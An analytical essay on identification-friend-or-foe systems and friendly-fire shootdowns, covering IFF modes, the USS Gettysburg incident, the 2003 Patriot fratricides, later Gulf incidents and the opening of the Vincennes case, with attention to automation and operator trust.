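The question can come in several forms, called modes, and each asks for something different.

| Mode | What the reply contains | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A two-digit code for the aircraft's mission or type | No |
| 2 | A four-digit code for the particular aircraft or unit | No |
| 3/A | A four-digit code assigned by air traffic control, civil or military | No |
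| C | Altitude | No |
| S | The aircraft's permanent address and other data | No |
| 4 | A timed reply that proves possession of the secret key | Yes |
| 5 | A more secure proof, plus an aircraft number and, if required, its position | Yes |

The unencrypted modes help sort traffic, and a Mode 3/A code that matches a filed flight plan is decent evidence that an aircraft is an airliner. But anyone can buy or build a transponder that sends these codes, so the codes don't prove that an aircraft is friendly.

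Mode 4 uses timing as the secret. The question contains a pattern of pulses, which the transponder combines with a secret key that usually changes daily. The result determines which of 16 possible delays, four microseconds apart, the transponder adds before it answers. The ship has the same key and knows which delay to expect. An enemy who guesses is right one time in 16, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is

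(1/16)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a trillion.

An enemy could still record a genuine question and retransmit it, so that friendly aircraft answered and gave away their positions. Changing the key often limits this, but the new keys have to be delivered and guarded. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that some American air-defence units in Europe found this work so burdensome that it stifled their training. A friendly aircraft that takes off with an outdated key can't give a valid answer.

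By the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency no longer considered Mode 4's encryption good enough, and American and NATO forces had largely moved to Mode 5 by about 2020. Mode 5 has a stronger cipher and spreads its signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to detect or jam. Each question is also tied to the time of day, so a recording quickly becomes useless. The transponder answers a last-chance question, meant for use just before firing, even if the pilot has left it on standby.

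These improvements make a valid reply very strong evidence that the sender is a friend. They help much less when there is no reply, because better encryption can't make a friend's broken transponder work.

### What silence is worth

A contact that doesn't reply may be a neutral, or a friend whose transponder is broken, whose key is wrong, or whose wing is blocking the antenna. A fault in the ship's receiver or software may also lose a friend's valid reply.

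How much silence proves therefore depends on how often friends' replies get through. Let h be the share of contacts that are hostile and r the chance that a friend's valid reply reaches the operator. If enemies never produce one and there are no neutrals about, then

probability that a silent contact is hostile = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r)).

Suppose that 10 of 100 aircraft are hostile. If 98 percent of friends' replies get through, about two friends are silent along with the ten hostile aircraft, so a silent contact is hostile about 85 percent of the time. If a fault on the ship loses half the replies, about 45 friends are silent, and the figure drops to 18 percent. If no replies get through, it is 10 percent, and silence gives the crew no information. These numbers are invented, but a real crew that doesn't know about such a fault will go on treating silence as equally strong evidence that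 an aircraft is hostile.

A fault on the ship is also much worse than a fault on one aircraft, because a broken interrogator can make every friendly aircraft in range look suspicious at once, while a broken transponder endangers only the aircraft carrying it.

How much harm this does depends on the rules of engagement. At the 1 percent threshold used earlier for a threatened aircraft carrier, the crew would fire in all three cases, so only the reply protects friendly forces. A crew with a 50 percent threshold would fire in the first case and hold fire in the other two, provided it knew about the fault.

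Some ships do have a true interlock based on IFF. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot, and the missile system will not let the crew fire at a target that has returned a valid reply.

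But unlike a nuclear weapon's strong link, which blocks the weapon until the right signal arrives, the Aegis rule allows firing until the right signal arrives. A cut cable, a wrong key or a software fault therefore leaves a friendly aircraft unprotected, whereas a fail-safe interlock would block the shot.

Designers can't simply reverse the rule and have a weapon fire only on a signal that marks an aircraft as hostile, because enemy aircraft don't send one. But they can avoid relying on IFF alone. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that 90 percent reliability is adequate if IFF is a final check added to existing procedures, but would be disastrous if IFF replaced them. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft approach a ship and the other procedures correctly identify all but ten. An IFF check that works nine times in ten and fails independently of those procedures reduces the ten to one.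 Used alone, the same check leaves 100 friendly aircraft unidentified.

### Protection that doesn't need a reply

A safe corridor is a route, usually with a set height and speed, that friendly aircraft follow home. Defenders can check an aircraft's route, height and speed by radar, even if its transponder has failed. But the aircraft has to be in the right place, the crew has to have the current plan, and an enemy who learns the route can use it too. Commanders also close areas of sky to their own aircraft, which keeps them away from friendly missiles and lets batteries fire there more freely.

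Orders about when to fire matter at least as much. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, so a missing reply isn't enough to justify firing. This is close to fail-safe for friends and neutrals, but it puts the ship in more danger. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, and the crew may not be able to identify it as hostile in that time.

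A surveillance aircraft can sometimes get such evidence by tracking an attacker from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, but this fails if the radar loses the attacker behind a mountain. Radar can also detect the spinning fan blades inside a jet's air intake, which slightly shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern characteristic of the engine. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that this identifies the engine, not the aircraft. Some American F-16s had a different engine from other F-16s, and a military transport had the same engine as the Boeing 757 airliner.

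Friendly forces can also exchange positions over a data link. Aircraft with Link 16, the main American and NATO network, regularly broadcast their identity and position, so a ship can receive both without sending a query. In principle, this is an independent backup for IFF.

### The night *Gettysburg* fired on its own side

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of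 "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not press their doubts hard enough. The summary doesn't mention equipment, which the report itself discusses at length.

*Gettysburg* had rejoined the carrier only three days earlier. Investigators found that the ship had worked with the group on seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes. Its IFF had been failing on and off throughout the cruise, at more than one step between the question and the label. Sailors described old replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that never appeared, and replies that didn't match the tracks from CEC, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

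Link 16 also had an outage, from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Zulu time (three hours behind local time in the Red Sea), according to Air Force Times. Commanders then switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships because the Houthis had responded early. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he raised it with his superiors. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

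The surveillance aircraft overhead also had radar problems, and *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before the shooting. While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, so the aircraft looked like unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025).

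The crew then identified one of these contacts as an anti-ship cruise missile. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu, *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were approaching the carrier to land. The first jet's crew watched the missile change course towards them and ejected just before it hit. They survived. The second jet's pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting for "one more second". The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, but the public accounts don't explain why it missed. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

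Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. At 11:25, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. Yet for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports, the group's battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire. An order could hardly have saved the first jet, and there would have been at most a minute to stop the second launch. But nobody could know during those five minutes that there would be no third launch. On the cruiser, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

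### Several safeguards, one program

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called the decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", as TWZ quotes the report. But they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

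Eyer, who wrote while the investigation was still under way, thought the Navy would probably blame one captain for problems that went well beyond the ship. In Eyer's account, one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the radar lost the aircraft during the helicopter landing, and when the radar picked it up again, the crew took it for a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly but couldn't make herself heard over the noise.

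Eyer also alleges that Aegis's command-and-decision software had three faults that nobody had told the crew about, and that it could delay Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports like that operator's. If so, three seemingly independent ways of recognising a friend passed through one program, and the accident was a common-cause failure. CEC might have provided a separate check, but Station HYPO says it was down and that the crew had not reported the outage.

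These details call for some caution because Eyer was not aboard and relied on unnamed people who each knew part of the story. The published accounts of the investigation don't confirm the three specific faults, but they do confirm the general picture. The report lists deficiencies in IFF and Link 16 position reports, and a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

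The fault affected the whole fleet, which is the best reason not to treat the incident as only one captain's mistake. Hodges may well have had enough information to hold fire, as the investigators concluded, but a more careful captain on another ship would have had the same software. If Eyer is right about the automatic Mode 5 check, the two launches also suggest that the check had no valid reply to act on for either track when the crew fired.

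The worst failure was arguably that the watch didn't know about the faults. Air Force Times quotes the investigation on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A cruiser under attack can't shut down when an interlock fails, as a microwave oven can. But an IFF fault could at least trigger a rule requiring a voice check before anyone fires on an unknown contact near the carrier's landing path. The check would take time, and a system with an intermittent fault might pass a test at nine o'clock and fail at eleven. The rule still seems better than depending on one shift to remember to tell the next about the fault.

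### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Gettysburg case is unusual in having a published investigation. Much less is public about the three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait at the start of the war with Iran. According to a Congressional Research Service count summarised in *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Scanlon, 2026), a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three by mistake on 1–2 March 2026. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected and survived.

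Other reports, including Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*, attribute the shootdown more generally to Kuwaiti defences. Both descriptions fit if the fighter was on air-defence duty. But the research service works from open sources and warns that its list may change, so the Kuwaiti jet is a well-sourced report, not an official finding. If it is correct, the pilot or a controller probably acted three times on one mistaken belief, rather than making three separate errors.

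The count doesn't show the cause. IFF is an obvious possible cause, because a question-and-answer system works between allies only if they have compatible equipment and current keys. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment was already worried about how much of this technology the United States could share with partners. But a transponder fault, a wrong key, a mistaken visual identification, a bad order from the ground or a valid reply that somebody ignored could each have produced the same result. In 2003, by contrast, investigators had good evidence that IFF had failed to protect a British jet from a Patriot battery in the Iraq war.

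### The F-16 near Hormuz

Early accounts of why the F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 conflicted. President Trump said that something might have hit the aircraft or that it might have had a fault. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Iran's Mehr news agency credited Iranian air defences, while Iran's military suggested that another American F-16 was responsible. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) says that by the next day the *New York Times* was reporting a second F-16 as the leading theory and an Iranian missile as the alternative.

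On 6 December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reproduces the statement, which doesn't name the other aircraft's type. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16. Slayton notes that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was continuing.

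None of this mentions IFF. Two American aircraft should have been able to exchange Mode 5 queries and replies, so it is reasonable to investigate whether a reply failed or was missing. But the pilot who fired may have aimed at a drone, and the missile may have locked onto the F-16 instead, in which case the original identification could have been correct.

The Pentagon's new term, "incorrect targeting," makes that possibility easier to miss because it suggests that somebody chose the wrong target, whereas "friendly fire" describes only who shot whom. The Pentagon made the change on the same day that Central Command used the new term for the F-16, before the military's investigators had finished determining the cause.

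## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the crews' screens showed an incoming missile. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, points out that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

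### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computer uses the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar tracks to label it as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. The two labels that mattered in 2003 were ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, on an arc that lets the computer estimate where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar, as the Shrikes that hit USS *Worden* did.

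Two soldiers sit in the control station, where each label appears as a symbol on a screen. They can select a track to see its speed and other data. A battalion command post compares tracks from several batteries and can give those batteries orders.

Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars*, he explains that the soldiers' next step depends on the battery's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode. A confused or slow crew may therefore let an enemy through in semi-automatic mode, but may let the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

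One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic at that altitude, and a nuclear war would have justified very high risks. Patriot operates lower down, where both aircraft and missiles fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

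In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot and kept relying on automatic mode after the war. In that mode, operators had few chances to correct one step and let the computer handle the rest.

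### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and the aircraft had not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The soldiers fired in what they believed was self-defence.

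The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot and its crew. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

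The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but a minute is probably closer, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and Hawley mentions the shorter time only in passing.

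The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The soldiers could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a pair of jets coming home. The poor connection may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Without them, the battery could send only the encrypted Mode 4 query.

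The missing codes may have mattered less than they seem to. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Loading the codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked, and it would not have worked if the whole transponder had lost power.

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no way of knowing that they needed to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. The inquiry rejected early rumours that they had left the equipment switched off, and found that they had followed the published speeds and heights for their return.

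The US and British governments emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British explanation is more useful, because occasional transponder failures are inevitable.

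### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board reports that the attackers believed the battery was hostile.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the soldiers had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the battery had identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, the crew could not have stopped a launch. A radar lock doesn't always lead to a launch, so the F-16 may not have been in immediate danger, but its pilot could not tell whether it was.

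The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, describes other allied pilots who tried to break a Patriot's lock by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling radar aircraft for help. Those calls were a check that didn't depend on the transponder, but they worked only if the message reached the right battery in time.

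### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This improvised interlock failed on 2 April.

That night, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to their carrier from a mission near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre confirmed it. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target.

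An officer in the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still on automatic. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two missiles hit White's aircraft and killed him.

The improvised interlock failed because one switch had two meanings. To the officer, "ready" meant that a launcher was prepared to fire, but the computer treated it as permission to fire, so an ordinary preparatory order removed the last barrier. A nuclear weapon's strong link avoids this confusion by requiring a pattern that is used for nothing else.

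According to The Washington Post, Central Command's published summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) independently supports Hawley's version. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, and his sources there said the order to bring the launchers up had set off an automatic launch.

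Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says the missile track was entirely false and came from electromagnetic interference. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that carries its own radar and destroys its target by colliding with it. Hawley believes they searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found White's jet instead.

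Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot since 1991, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. He also noted that interceptors had changed course considerably to reach the friendly aircraft, which fits Hawley's account of this case. But according to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody may ever reconstruct the error exactly.

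Central Command found that each battery's report made the operators more confident that the missile was real. But if the same interference affected both radars, their agreement was a common-cause failure, and the second report added almost no evidence of a missile.

The battalion had seen warning signs. Riggs's team was in its operations centre in Kuwait before the invasion when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" because what the screen showed as a missile was a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also been seeing false missiles, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait, as an internal Army document acknowledged.

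Even so, some crews held fire when their displays showed missiles. At another battery, about 100 miles south of the one that fired, soldiers saw White's lead aircraft turn into a missile symbol. Riggs's sources say that officers there held fire despite orders to launch, because they wanted to examine the flight data first. They had more time because they were farther from the front. The next day, the display at the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once after the battery lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the display.

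### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance and found three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Links between Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

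An Army briefing reported by Government Executive helps explain the first of these failures. In earlier tests, aircraft transponders became overloaded because so many stations were querying them. The briefing also said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

During the 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. With numbers this lopsided, even very accurate software produces a high proportion of false alarms. Suppose that it recognises all nine missiles but misreads one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. That gives

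41,000 / 10,000 ≈ 4 false alarms,

so the share of alarms that are really friendly aircraft is

4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 31 percent.

If the software misreads one sortie in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms, and the share rises to

41 / (41 + 9) = 82 percent.

To keep friendly aircraft to 1 percent of engagements, the software could misidentify only about one sortie in 450,000. American batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. That is about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but the software must have misidentified aircraft more often than that, because crews caught some of the errors in time.

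The number of batteries made matters worse. The coalition deployed about 60, so if every battery had been able to see every flight, there would have been

41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million

opportunities for a mistake. Many flights never came near most of the batteries, but the board still put the possible observations in the millions. At that scale, an error that happened once in a million observations could produce a couple of misread aircraft.

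If there had been 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same software's four misread aircraft would have made up less than half a percent of its alarms. A test that fires many missiles at a battery can therefore make alarms seem almost always right, while a crew may be wrong to believe an alarm when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

An independent IFF check that worked nine times in ten would cut friendly aircraft's share of alarms from 31 percent to about 4 percent, but only if every false alarm came from a real aircraft that the computer had mislabelled. Neither a track created by interference nor a real missile can answer an IFF query, so a missing reply would not help a crew tell them apart. If Riggs is right that there were hundreds of false tracks, tracks created by interference may have been far more common than mislabelled aircraft.

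### Would slower crews have been safer?

The automation also did much of what the Army wanted. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and one as a probable success.

Patriot's earlier record is a reason to doubt claims of its success. After the 1991 war, the Army first said that it had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, but a congressional study found good evidence for at most four, according to the Los Angeles Times. The claims for 2003 are better supported, because enough other sensors observed eight of the engagements to confirm them, though the board noted that the missiles Patriot faced in 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight.

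A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, so it travels about 30 kilometres while a crew spends half a minute checking it. If many missiles arrived at once, people could not keep up by deciding on each one separately. Hawley warned about automation for years, but he accepts that a battery needs a high degree of it in such an attack.

Under the earlier rule for deciding when to shoot, the case for firing is even stronger. If 31 percent of alarms are friends, 69 percent are real, and firing does less expected harm as long as letting a missile through is at least about half as bad as shooting down a friend. Even if only 18 percent are real, firing does less expected harm if letting a missile through is about five times as bad. That could easily be true for a battery protecting thousands of soldiers from a possible chemical warhead. A crew with no information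 except the alarm might therefore be right to fire, even if it would probably hit a friend. The remedy is to give the crew better information, since telling it to hesitate would not improve the evidence.

But the argument from speed is incomplete, because a wrong label can itself create the deadline. A battery has no reason to hurry when a Tornado is descending to land. Once the computer labels the plane an anti-radiation missile, the soldiers have about a minute to act, which doesn't give them the time they need to discover the mistake.

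After White's death, the Air Force overcorrected. It barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley says there is often too little time to get approval against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

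### Why the crews trusted the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley led the investigating team, which read the inquiries' papers, interviewed specialists and watched crews train and operate.

The team traced the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had carefully worked out what those tasks were, or whether people could do them. As the Army added more automation over 25 years, the soldiers' job changed from controlling each engagement to supervising the computer that did.

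Supervising a computer may be harder than making every decision, which forces an operator to keep up with what is happening. A supervisor can watch correct decisions for weeks and then have seconds to recognise a wrong one. Hawley argues that people are poor at staying alert when nothing unusual happens, and that long periods without errors make them check less. They also lose practice at the tasks the computer has taken over.

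Training did little to make up for this. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training never covered this. The Army's inquiry criticised crews' training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. After 1991, the Army had also shortened training and used less experienced crews. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

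Hawley had made much the same argument in 1992, in a working paper that the laboratory later published as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). One of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This makes Hawley's explanation more convincing than one invented after the accidents, but he also had a reason to see them as proof that he had been right.

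A study of two shootdowns can't measure how much difference better training would have made. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have lacked a wider air picture however well the Army had trained them. Another battery checked its data and spared White's lead aircraft, which suggests that checking could save a jet, but that battery also had more time. Training, information and time all seem to matter, and their effects can't be separated using the 2003 cases.

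Hawley thought it unfair to blame the operators, who had done what the Army taught them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it believed the officer should have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. The Washington Post reported that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What changed afterwards

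*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the most direct fix, a control called Weapon Safe. While it is on, the battery can't fire at a track until an operator explicitly agrees to that engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby, and it should prevent a repeat of the confusion over "ready", because readying a launcher no longer counts as consent to fire. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew meant to fire at what they took for a missile.

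The Royal Air Force's commander-in-chief recommended testing every aircraft's IFF transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The warning would let a crew switch to the procedure for returning without a working transponder, though it would not make the transponder more reliable. The RAF also sped up the fitting of a new IFF system, which 67 Tornados were due to receive by the end of 2004 and the rest of its aircraft by 2007, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

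Patriot's software and command arrangements proved harder to fix. In 2006, the Army tested a major software update meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq, and a new coordination centre that would give battalions a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Training for the test had fallen short in much the same ways as before the war. The Army nevertheless mostly ignored these problems in its request to release the software.

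The Army also lacked the equipment to test Patriot under the conditions that had caused trouble. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that in 2006 the Army had only one of the simulators it needed, so it could not thoroughly test a whole battalion against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A flight test of improved classification software in December 2007 produced no result because both targets failed.

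By 2010 the Army had a second simulator. Another software version performed better against some threats and worse against others. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* concluded that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". A later major version completed its operational test in November 2017. DOT&E judged that the data supported fielding it but classified the detailed results, so the public can't tell how often it still misidentifies friendly aircraft.

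Soldiers' attitude to the computer has changed more clearly. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and that instructors taught trainees to question its labels and practise with incidents like those of 2003. But the Army had not lengthened training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. The Air Force kept its authority over Patriot launches. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

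## What did the Vincennes show about a person as the last safeguard?

The Patriot crews of 2003 believed computers that had mislabelled friendly aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake. Their computer correctly tracked Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed over the Persian Gulf, but they took it for a descending fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died, including 65 children.

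The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its radar measured and many of the buttons the crew pressed. The American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense published the inquiry's report, with many deletions, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also investigated. In its *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), submitted to the International Court of Justice, Iran complained that ICAO had taken much of its account from the American report.

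### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

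That morning, Iranian gunboats fired at the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. By 10:13 local time the cruiser and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were shooting at the boats. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes late.

| Time | Aegis recording: distance and altitude | Events on the ships |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
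| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Another American frigate, *Sides*, prepares to lock a fire-control radar onto it |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | *Vincennes* sends her first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | *Vincennes* tells her admiral that she will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
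| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent soon follow |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers has turned the firing key, and the first missile leaves |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. It had stayed inside its corridor, climbed throughout and flown no faster than about 385 knots. Aegis had recorded only one identification code from it, the civil code 6760.

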